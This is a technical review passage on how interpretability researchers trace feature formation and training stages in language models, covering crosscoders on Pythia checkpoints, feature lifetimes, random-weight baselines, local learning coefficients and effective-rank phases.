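A probe can only find concepts that a researcher has already named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns from the activations themselves:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of f shows how strongly one feature responds to the current token, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty on active features that keeps most entries of f at zero. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describe what the passages have in common, such as plural nouns.

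Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint are hard to compare, which makes it difficult to follow features through training. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 at one checkpoint may correspond to feature 4,071 at the next, or to nothing. Matching features by direction is unreliable because the directions move during training. *Learning to Read Out* points out that dictionaries trained with different seeds also learn partly different features. A feature without a match may therefore have disappeared from the model or may only be missing from the later dictionary.

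### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. If a_t(x) is the activation at checkpoint t for token x, the crosscoder computes:

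f(x) = σ(Σ_t W_enc,t a_t(x) + b_enc)

â_t(x) = W_dec,t f(x) + b_dec,t

The function σ sets weak responses to zero. Every checkpoint contributes to the same list of feature activations f(x), but each has its own decoder to turn that list back into its own activations. A feature therefore responds to essentially the same tokens throughout training, while its direction and strength can change. The loss adds up the errors and penalties for all checkpoints:

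loss = Σ_t ‖a_t(x) − â_t(x)‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω(f_i(x) × ‖w_i,t‖)

Here w_i,t is the decoder vector of feature i at checkpoint t, and ‖w_i,t‖ is its length, or norm. Ω is a penalty that levels off for large values, so it roughly counts the active features.

The decoder norm shows how strong a feature is at each checkpoint. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on a plural noun, and its decoder norm is 0.05 at step 64 and 1.5 at step 10,000. It then adds a vector of length 0.1 to the first reconstruction and one of length 3 to the second. If the model does not yet represent plurals at step 64, a longer decoder vector there would increase both the error and the penalty, so training the crosscoder shrinks that vector. Only a feature's relative norms across checkpoints are meaningful, because doubling all of its decoder vectors and halving its activation would leave the reconstructions unchanged.

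Ge and colleagues used probes to check whether decoder norm measures a feature's strength. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a given feature was active. Probe error and decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87, so the probes tended to be more accurate when the norm was larger. This supports using the norm as a measure of strength, but the labels came from the crosscoder itself, so the test doesn't show that the model uses these features.

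Because a crosscoder shares each feature's activations across checkpoints, a gradual change in what a feature responds to could look like a replacement. If a detector for a few plural words gradually broadened to cover all plural nouns, a crosscoder would probably represent it as one feature that fades and another that emerges. Crosscoders are also large. The biggest one for the 160-million-parameter model had 98,304 features and covered 32 checkpoints, which takes about 4.8 billion encoder and decoder weights, 30 times the model's parameter count.

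### Features that fade and features that form

Ge and colleagues studied the middle layer of each model at 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Most features followed one of two courses. "Initialisation features" existed in the untrained network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. "Emergent features" began to form at about step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Some formed abruptly and others gradually.

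The number of initialisation features depends on which checkpoints the researcher includes. Pythia has several checkpoints from its first few steps, when the weights have hardly moved, and including them leads a crosscoder to use more features to represent the untrained network. In *Learning to Read Out*, which applied a crosscoder to weights instead of activations, 24% of the features for Pythia-1B peaked early and then decayed. Leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced this to 0.02%.

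Most emergent features kept their norms above a threshold of 0.3 for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and survived to the end would be above the threshold at 66% of checkpoints. The typical emergent feature must therefore have formed early and lasted through nearly all of the remaining training.

Feature directions changed sharply around step 1,000, with a feature's directions before and after almost at right angles. Later changes were more gradual. This fits the moving directions that probes found in BERT. But the measurement covers emergent features, whose decoder vectors were short before step 1,000. The direction of a very short vector may be mostly noise, so part of the apparent turn could come from features that did not yet exist.

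Ge and colleagues tested whether simpler features come first by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme found in diverse contexts). More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309, so complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variation in when features peak.

They also used fixed rules to find certain features in the larger model. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000–5,000. Features that respond to a repeated pair of tokens, which the team calls induction features, appeared later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, induction heads formed within the first 5 billion tokens, which would be about step 2,400 in Pythia. The late features therefore probably appeared after the mechanism first formed,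 and may be more specialised products of it.

### Word statistics before features

The loss falls fastest in the first thousand steps, before most emergent features exist. Ge and colleagues attribute this to a statistical learning phase, in which the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow one another. In the feature learning phase that follows, further progress depends on sparse features.

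Their evidence is that the model's predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, as the loss approached the lowest value that a model using only those statistics could reach. This agrees with the order that Michaelov and colleagues found for word sequences in ordinary text, and resembles the token-frequency stage of the Markov chain models.

The team also measured how much room each feature has to itself:

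D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

The vector ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. Two features of length 1 at right angles each have a D of 1, for a total of 2. If they point in the same direction, each has a D of 1/2, for a total of 1. In both Pythia models, the total D over all features fell and then rose around the turning point. Ge and colleagues infer that the initialisation features moved closer together to make room for new ones.

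These results suggest a change in what the model learns, but the boundary between the phases is less clear. A model can store word statistics in features that each respond to a single token, and the untrained network already has such features. The model may therefore be using features even when few new ones appear.

### What happened at step 1,000

Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 are too far apart to show exactly when the change happened. But the change is not an artifact of these gaps, because the closely spaced earlier checkpoints show that most emergent features had not formed much before step 512.

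Learning-rate warm-up is harder to rule out. Pythia's learning rate rises gradually until step 1,430, so warm-up ends close to when the features change. *Learning to Read Out* provides the most relevant test, but it concerns the readout, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each token. In three Pythia models, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600.

The researchers then trained models with 31 million parameters and varied only the learning rate of the readout. The median readout feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate, and at step 32 with four times the normal rate. Halving the warm-up from 1,430 to 715 steps did not move the peak.

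This is some evidence against warm-up as the cause, but the test could easily have missed an effect. If the learning rate rises linearly, halving the warm-up doubles the rate at every early step. Since a fourfold increase moved the peak by only one checkpoint, a doubling might have moved it by half a checkpoint, too little to detect. The peak at step 64 also came long before the end of either warm-up. Each condition had only one run, and features in a middle layer may behave differently from the readout.

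The evidence supports at most a major change between roughly steps 512 and 2,000, and how much warm-up contributes to it is unknown. A better test would be to train the same Pythia model with several warm-up lengths, save frequent checkpoints in that range and fit a crosscoder to the middle layer.

Because the readout develops slowly, it also affects estimates of when a model acquires a concept if they are based on the model's output. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a probe could detect almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between verb forms at chance. Raising the readout's learning rate in the small models narrowed the early gap between what probes could detect and what the models predicted, with little effect on the final loss. Part of the delay before a capability appears may therefore come from the readout.

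### Which features matter for a task

A strong feature may be irrelevant to the task of interest. To estimate how much each feature contributed to a task, Ge and colleagues multiplied its activation by the rate at which the task score changes with that activation. They averaged the rate over several activation levels, because the rate at a single level can be misleading. The tasks included subject–verb agreement, continuing a repeated sequence and naming the right person in a sentence about two people.

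In the smaller model, removing a few dozen of the highest-ranked features disrupted each task, and keeping only a few dozen recovered most of the performance. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns emerged before features that mark phrases like "near the desk". Three different features made the largest contribution at different points in training. The model therefore kept changing how it solved the task, so a mechanism found in the final checkpoint may differ from the one that first produced correct answers.

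*Crosscoding Through Time* focuses on this kind of change. The researchers chose three checkpoints at a time from periods when accuracy or internal activity changed, instead of covering all of training. They did this for models with about a billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and multilingual BLOOM families. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features.

They defined a feature's indirect effect (IE) as the change in a task score m when they set the feature to zero:

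m = ln p(wrong verb) − ln p(right verb)

IE = m without the feature − m with the feature

A positive effect means that the feature helps the model choose the right verb. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) at checkpoint c is that checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

If removing a feature changes m by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 at the three checkpoints, its relative effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These are examples from Pythia-1B:

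| What the feature detects | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion tokens | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the features continued to change. Many of the most important early features detected particular tokens or parts of words, while later ones more often detected grammatical categories. OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer period. The way a model reaches its answers can therefore change substantially while its accuracy stays flat.

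The measure ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps early and hurts later can have the same values as one that always helps. As a model becomes more confident, the differences between its log probabilities grow, which could raise the relative effect of many features at the last checkpoint. The descriptions are also partly subjective, although the people who wrote them did not see the relative effects.

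To check the measure, the team removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time. In Pythia, the ratio of the resulting changes at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with relative indirect effect and 0.79 with relative decoder norm. The higher correlation is partly expected, because indirect effects are estimates of what removal would do. Still, the result shows that a change in a feature's norm is an imperfect guide to a change in its importance.

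### Features shared between languages

The same team used BLOOM to compare languages. On an English and French agreement task, several features that mattered at 6 billion tokens, such as a detector for the main verb in English, responded to only one language. Later features more often responded to several languages. One responded to words for "boss", including the English "chief" and the Portuguese "chefe".

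By 341 billion tokens, number agreement in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese relied on more of the same features than earlier in training, although the overlap dipped at 55 billion tokens. Arabic and Hindi shared less, and most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets. The researchers suggest that Arabic and Hindi may require separate features because their agreement systems are more complex.

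Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found a similar trend without a learned dictionary. For 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", they measured how well each MLP neuron in BLOOM predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. As training progressed, the same neurons increasingly predicted the same concept in different languages. When they activated neurons identified from Spanish text, a later checkpoint produced related text in English. This makes it less likely that the merging of languages is an artefact of crosscoders.

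### A small group of lasting features

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, returned to separate autoencoders, training one for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They paired features at neighbouring checkpoints by how closely their activations correlated on 20,000 tokens, and accepted a pair only if the correlation was at least 0.5. Unlike a crosscoder, this method allows a feature's responses to change between checkpoints, but a feature can seem to disappear when one dictionary has only failed to capture it.

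A feature counted as a carrier if it remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 carriers and the larger one had 49. In the smaller model, 73% of the carriers already existed at step 1,000, compared with 59% in the larger one.

Stecher and colleagues report that features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Their only checkpoints from that period are steps 0 and 1,000, so they can't tell when within it the changes happened. The rate also depends heavily on the length of the intervals. In Pythia-410M, counting each token on which a new feature is active as one birth, they found 1.41 million births between steps 0 and 1,000 and 287,000 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The count fell by a factor of five, but the rate per step fell by a factor of 44 because the second interval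 is nine times as long.

If poor matching produced the same number of false births in every comparison, this division alone would make the rate appear to fall ninefold. The raw count also drops, which suggests that early training really is more turbulent, as the crosscoder results also indicate. However, the figure of 40 does not reliably measure how much more turbulent it is.

To test whether the carriers matter, the researchers removed whole groups of features from all four layers at once:

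| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 nats | 0.52 nats |
| Similarly broad features that lasted less long | 0.57 nats | 0.14 nats |
| Narrow features | −0.01 nats | 0.24 nats |

The carriers had the largest effect in both models, but in the smaller model their 95% interval (0.51 to 1.26) overlaps considerably with that of the shorter-lived broad features (0.27 to 0.90).

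The carriers with the largest effect were the hardest to describe. Removing the 19 whose meaning was unclear raised the smaller model's loss by 0.91 nats, about as much as removing all 51. Many of the 19 responded to fragments of characters or to encoding errors. Removing the 32 that had clear descriptions, such as words that begin a sentence, raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that recognisable concepts form an early core that the model depends on.

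The researchers also used a classifier to predict from step 1,000 which features would become carriers. Given one future carrier and one other feature, it ranked the carrier higher about 80% of the time. But carriers are rare, so only 4 of the 37 features it ranked highest in the smaller model became carriers. The number of different tokens a feature responded to was among the best predictors. Features that respond to many tokens may also be easier for separately trained dictionaries to rediscover, so some of their apparent stability could come from the method.

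### How few components preserve behaviour

A group of features is functionally sufficient if it can replace the full activation without changing the model's predictions much. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) tests for this at eight checkpoints of seven language models. It uses four older methods of splitting activations into components, such as singular value decomposition, instead of sparse autoencoders.

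For each layer and checkpoint, they gave every component a weight z_i between 0 and 1, where 0 removes it and 1 keeps it in full. They then chose the weights to minimise

preservation loss + λ Σ z_i

and put the weighted reconstruction back into the model. The preservation loss measured either the error in the activations or the change in the model's predictions. These are the median results on new text:

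| What the weights preserve | Share of capacity kept | Change in predictions, relative to the loss | Accuracy lost | Activation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 points | 0.215 |
| Predictions | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 points | 0.959 |

Replacing every activation with the average one would give an activation error of 1. The small set of components that preserved predictions was therefore almost useless for reconstructing activations. Most of the variation in a layer's activations seems to have little effect on the model's output, at least for the next token. A dictionary that reconstructs activations well may use much of its capacity on that variation and still miss a small part that does affect predictions.

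Despite its title, the study does not show when models learn individual concepts. Bernas and colleagues state that they neither identify the first checkpoint at which a set of components becomes sufficient nor follow individual components through training. In the Pythia models, replacing activations changed the predictions more at later checkpoints, while in EuroBERT-210M, which predicts hidden words, it changed them less. Early predictions may simply be easier to preserve because they depend less on context.

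### Interpretable features in random networks

The most serious objection to using dictionaries is that they find features with clear descriptions even in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature from examples, then used that description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature.

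In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network normally gives the same token the same starting vector, so a dictionary can find a feature for "cat" without the network having learned anything about cats.

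Features in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. A good description of a feature is therefore weak evidence of learning, but a feature that responds to many different words, such as plural nouns for people, is harder to explain by token identity alone.

This also explains why Ge and colleagues found features at step 0. Including that checkpoint gives a crosscoder its own baseline. If a feature has almost no strength there and a large norm later, it must reflect something that changed in training. The triplets in *Crosscoding Through Time* lack this baseline, so their token detectors at 1 billion tokens could partly be left over from the untrained network.

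Step 0 is an imperfect baseline because training changes the size of the weights, which can affect a dictionary whether or not the model has learned any concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore also tested models with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. On several measures, these models resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 checkpoints did.

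### Checking the dictionary

Before interpreting a change in the features, a researcher should check that the dictionary works about equally well at every checkpoint. The most useful test is to replace the model's activations with their reconstructions and measure the rise in loss. For the Pythia-1B triplet in *Crosscoding Through Time*, the rise was 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end of training. With reconstructed activations, the final model gave the right tokens about 58% as much probability (geometric average) as it did with the originals. The crosscoder therefore missed more of what the final model used, and some late features may be absent from the analysis. The low early figure is weaker evidence of a good reconstruction, because errors in the activations raise the loss less when the model already predicts badly.

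A failing dictionary can make a model appear to lose most of its features. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues saw the number of active features fall from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, although the model's loss kept improving. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with their reconstructions did more damage than replacing them with their average. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data barely helped. The model's activations had changed in a way that this kind of autoencoder could not represent, so the missing features are weak evidence of which concepts the layer had lost.

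Dead features, which never activate on any token in the test text, are another warning sign because they leave the dictionary with less capacity than its size suggests. The crosscoder for the Pythia-1B triplet had only 19 dead features out of 16,384, while a crosscoder for two distant OLMo checkpoints, at 33 billion and about 3 trillion tokens, had 425. That share is still small, but it suggests that very different checkpoints are harder to describe with one dictionary.

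Ablation, or removing features to measure their effect, needs a control and separate test examples. *Learning to Read Out* chose eight readout features on half of the agreement sentences and tested them on the other half, using activations from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B and a reconstruction of the final readout. Removing the eight features lowered accuracy from 90% to 49%, while removing random features of similar strength gave 93% and keeping only the eight gave 94%. The eight features therefore carried the information about agreement in this reconstruction, but the model had a different readout at step 1,000, so the test does not show that it used them then.

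Finally, researchers should repeat the analysis with dictionaries that differ in seed, size and sparsity. *Crosscoding Through Time* found similar reconstruction losses across seeds, but this doesn't establish that the dictionaries contain the same features. In *Learning to Read Out*, the timing of the main change in the readout was much more stable across dictionaries than the shares of features that faded early, persisted or emerged late. The change fell in the same interval for 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries and in an adjacent interval for the other, while the shares varied with dictionary size and sparsity.

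## Locating stages of training from whole-model measures

A sparse dictionary gives researchers thousands of features to interpret. They can instead reduce each checkpoint to one or two numbers and look for points in training where the curve of those numbers changes direction. They then search for what the model learned at those points.

### The local learning coefficient

Suppose training has reached weights that no small change can improve. Many nearby settings of the weights will be almost as good. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of these settings shrinks as the standard for "almost as good" gets stricter.

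If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4). The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients at the best weight, w = 0.

| Tolerance ε | Acceptable range, loss w² | Acceptable range, loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.632 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.200 |

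Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the first range tenfold and the second only about threefold. With many weights, the volume is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient and c a constant (a logarithmic factor can also appear). Each independent weight with a squared effect on the loss adds 1/2 to λ, one with a fourth-power effect adds 1/4, and an unused weight adds nothing. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ therefore has a coefficient of 1. This is why researchers read λ as the model's effective complexity. It does not measure steepness, since a loss of 100w² also has a coefficient of 1/2.

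### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate such a volume for millions of weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced an estimate based on a random walk that starts at the checkpoint's weights w\*. In the basic version set out in *From Global to Local* (2025), each step computes the gradient g of the loss on a random batch and changes the weights by

Δw = −(s/2) × [nβg + γ(w − w\*)] + √s × random noise

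Here s is the step size. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them away. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w\*)

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the walk avoids high losses.

The one-weight model shows why this works. If the loss is w² and γ is negligible, a long walk visits each w with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²). The average loss is then 1/(2nβ), which gives an estimate of 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

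The theory applies only where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, which is rarely true midway through training. In practice, a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint gives stable estimates even then, but nobody has fully explained why.

### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient during the training of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it was nearly flat on a logarithmic time axis. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads within each stage.

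| Training steps | What the model learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Common pairs of tokens | Its predictions came within 0.3 nats of the pair frequencies in the data |
| 900–6,500 | Longer sequences, including patterns with gaps | It got better at common sequences of three and four tokens, and removing position information began to hurt |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads attended more to the previous token |
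| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Two second-layer heads scored higher on a test for induction heads, and the model made better use of its context |
| 17,000–50,000 | Unknown | The team found no significant change |

The order of the stages fits the findings of Michaelov and colleagues on word sequences and of Olsson and colleagues on induction heads. The first four stages appeared with all five seeds. The unexplained stage covers two thirds of training. It split in two with three of the seeds, but estimates that late are noisy.

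The boundaries don't reliably show when a mechanism starts to form. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to read each other's output during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions had measurably changed. The coefficient fell during the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler while new heads were forming. Hoogland and colleagues could not explain why.

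They expected stages because of a result in Bayesian statistics. Given n examples, Bayesian inference favours the group of similar solutions with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose one solution has a loss of 1.00 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.99 and a coefficient of 50. Bayesian inference favors the simpler solution until n reaches about 43,000, then abruptly switches to the more accurate one. But gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and this kind of switch explains rises in the coefficient but not falls.

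### A coefficient for each attention head

A single number for the whole model cannot show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same small transformer but let the random walk change only one head's weights at a time. The coefficient curves of the 16 heads started out similar and gradually diverged. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape recovered the types, such as induction heads, that the team had assigned from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many token patterns had higher coefficients than heads that followed a simple rule.

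The team could also change the text used to measure the loss. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. The team therefore predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. As expected, removing it most harmed the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

The same method led to a previously undescribed mechanism. Some first-layer heads seemed to lose information about simple token patterns midway through training. The team suspected that these heads had begun to support second-layer heads that handle more complex patterns, and tested this on nested brackets. Patching showed that a second-layer head for matching brackets came to depend on the first-layer heads at about the predicted time.

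These checks matter because nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer. Wang and colleagues trust the ordering of their estimates but not the values.

### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced for small language models, connect each head to individual predictions. The random walk disturbs a head's weights, and the researcher checks whether the changes that hurt the model overall also hurt its prediction of a particular token:

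susceptibility = −covariance(change in overall loss, change in token loss − change in overall loss)

Suppose there are two equally likely disturbances. One raises the overall loss by 0.02 and the loss on the token "cat" by 0.12, and the other changes neither. The covariance is 0.0005, so the susceptibility is −0.0005. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict "cat", and a positive value suggests that it hinders that prediction. Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility approximates how much the head's learning coefficient would change if "cat" became slightly more common in that context.

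In the 3-million-parameter transformer, every token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) plots each set as a point on a two-dimensional map at four checkpoints. At step 900, a single direction accounted for 99% of the variation. It separated tokens that most heads helped to predict from tokens that most heads made harder to predict. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction heads were forming, tokens that completed a repeated pair moved away from the rest.

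The map also showed an unexpected group, which the team called the "spacing fin". It contained spaces that followed other spaces, and those with more spaces before them tended to lie further out. The model may have learned to count spaces, but the team did not identify a mechanism. The pattern probably depends partly on the tokenizer, which often treats spaces as separate tokens. Maps of this kind also distort distances, but the group stayed separate when the team changed the map's main setting, and three other seeds gave similar maps.

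*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens, half of which matched features from sparse autoencoders. These matches are some evidence that the two methods detect the same structure, but Heap and colleagues found interpretable autoencoder features even in random networks, so a match does not prove that the model learned the pattern.

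### How widely the representations spread

Other whole-model measures use activations instead of the loss. A common one is the effective rank, which Truong measured in the embeddings of small networks that grokked. If p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variance, but 2.6 when one has 70% and the other three have 10% each. A related measure, spectral decay, is the exponent α in the approximation that the i-th largest variance is proportional to i^−α. With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth.

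Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, calculated both from the last layer's activations at the final token of each text. In Pythia and OLMo-2 models, they found three phases:

1. During learning-rate warm-up, the effective rank collapses. The models produce repetitive text, as Gopalani and Hu also observed early in training.
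2. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the effective rank grows two- to threefold.
3. In the "compression-seeking" phase, the variance becomes concentrated in fewer directions again.

To relate the phases to behaviour, the team compared Pythia's predictions with those of a model that finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also appears in the training data and counts what followed it there. In 72% of cases that stretch was at most four tokens long. The two models' predictions agreed most towards the end of the second phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mainly in the third phase, while accuracy on science questions improved in both the second and third.

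Li and colleagues associate the third phase with learning to use longer contexts, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. One of their experiments makes it doubtful that the concentration of variance itself helps. Pythia-1B answered 84% of science questions correctly before they removed its ten highest-variance directions and 85% after. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 23%, about what guessing among four answers would give.

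The phases may have more to do with word frequencies than with any capability. The team reproduced them in a simple linear classifier that had more classes than dimensions, with some classes much more common than others. The common classes separated first. Rare classes then had to share the existing directions, and the strongest directions grew fastest. Compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for all of them.

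### Results from 2026

New training runs have reproduced parts of this pattern. Cheng and colleagues saw expansion followed by compression, but at different times in different layers. The model they had first trained on formal derivations did best on their tasks and also became the most compressed. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a randomly initialised model trained on time series also went through the collapse and expansion, so these phases are not specific to language. A model already trained on text seemed to skip the collapse.

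Different measures do not agree on where the boundaries lie, or even on whether they exist:

- Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured how easily activations distinguish one document from others and how many directions they vary in within a document. In Pythia-1.4B, they place the main transition between steps 256 and 512.
- *The Ignition Index* (2026) applied an automatic test for breaks to a measure based on probing tasks. It detected a break at step 256 in Pythia-410M but none in Pythia-1.4B.
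- In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, the largest change in Pythia-6.9B came between steps 512 and 8,000.
- *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes expansion followed by compression in larger models, but markedly different behaviour in a model with 1 billion parameters.

A stage boundary therefore depends on the chosen measure as well as on the model.

Training settings can also change the effective rank without a matching change in ability. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained 108 small models and measured the effective rank of the readout. Larger batches consistently raised it and weaker weight decay lowered it, with no consistent effect on performance. Some models of the same size had nearly the same loss, but their effective ranks differed by a factor of two. None of the geometric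 measures it tested reliably predicted performance. These results are a good reason not to compare the effective rank of models trained with different settings. They do not refute the phases within a single run, because the study compared finished models.

### Sampler settings and cost

Estimates of the learning coefficient also depend on the settings of the random walk used to compute them. Hoogland and colleagues report that the estimate explodes if the gradient term is too large, does not settle if the steps are too small, and can be far too low if the pull toward the starting weights is so weak that the walk reaches weights with lower loss. Settings that work at the final checkpoint may fail at an earlier one. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports that some walks diverged even in the tests used to choose the settings.

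The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice of time axis, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. A convincing boundary should still appear after reasonable changes to all of these.

Estimating the coefficient for every checkpoint of the small language model took about 200 GPU-hours. The compute required seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same procedure would take about 470,000 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters. With fewer walks, each additional seed took about two TPU-hours, but the estimates were probably noisier. Effective rank takes much less compute because it requires only the activations from about 10,000 texts at each checkpoint.

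### Whether the stages predict anything

In all of this work, researchers looked for changes that coincided with each stage before naming it. If a team tracks enough measures of behaviour, some are likely to change during any given stage by chance. None of the studies reports a stage boundary that revealed a new capability before an ordinary test could detect it.

Hoogland and colleagues came closest with a second model, which they trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. Its coefficient fell for a long time while its performance on typical inputs kept improving. When the team tested the model on unusually large inputs, they found that its performance on them was getting worse. The falling coefficient was a reason to investigate that period, but it didn't indicate what to test, and routine tests on large inputs would have revealed the same weakness.

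A fairer trial would fix the sampler settings and the rule for placing stage boundaries in advance, then apply them to a new training run. One group could choose checkpoints to study using only the coefficient, while another studied the same number of randomly chosen checkpoints. If the first group found more new capabilities, the coefficient would have proved useful for choosing checkpoints.
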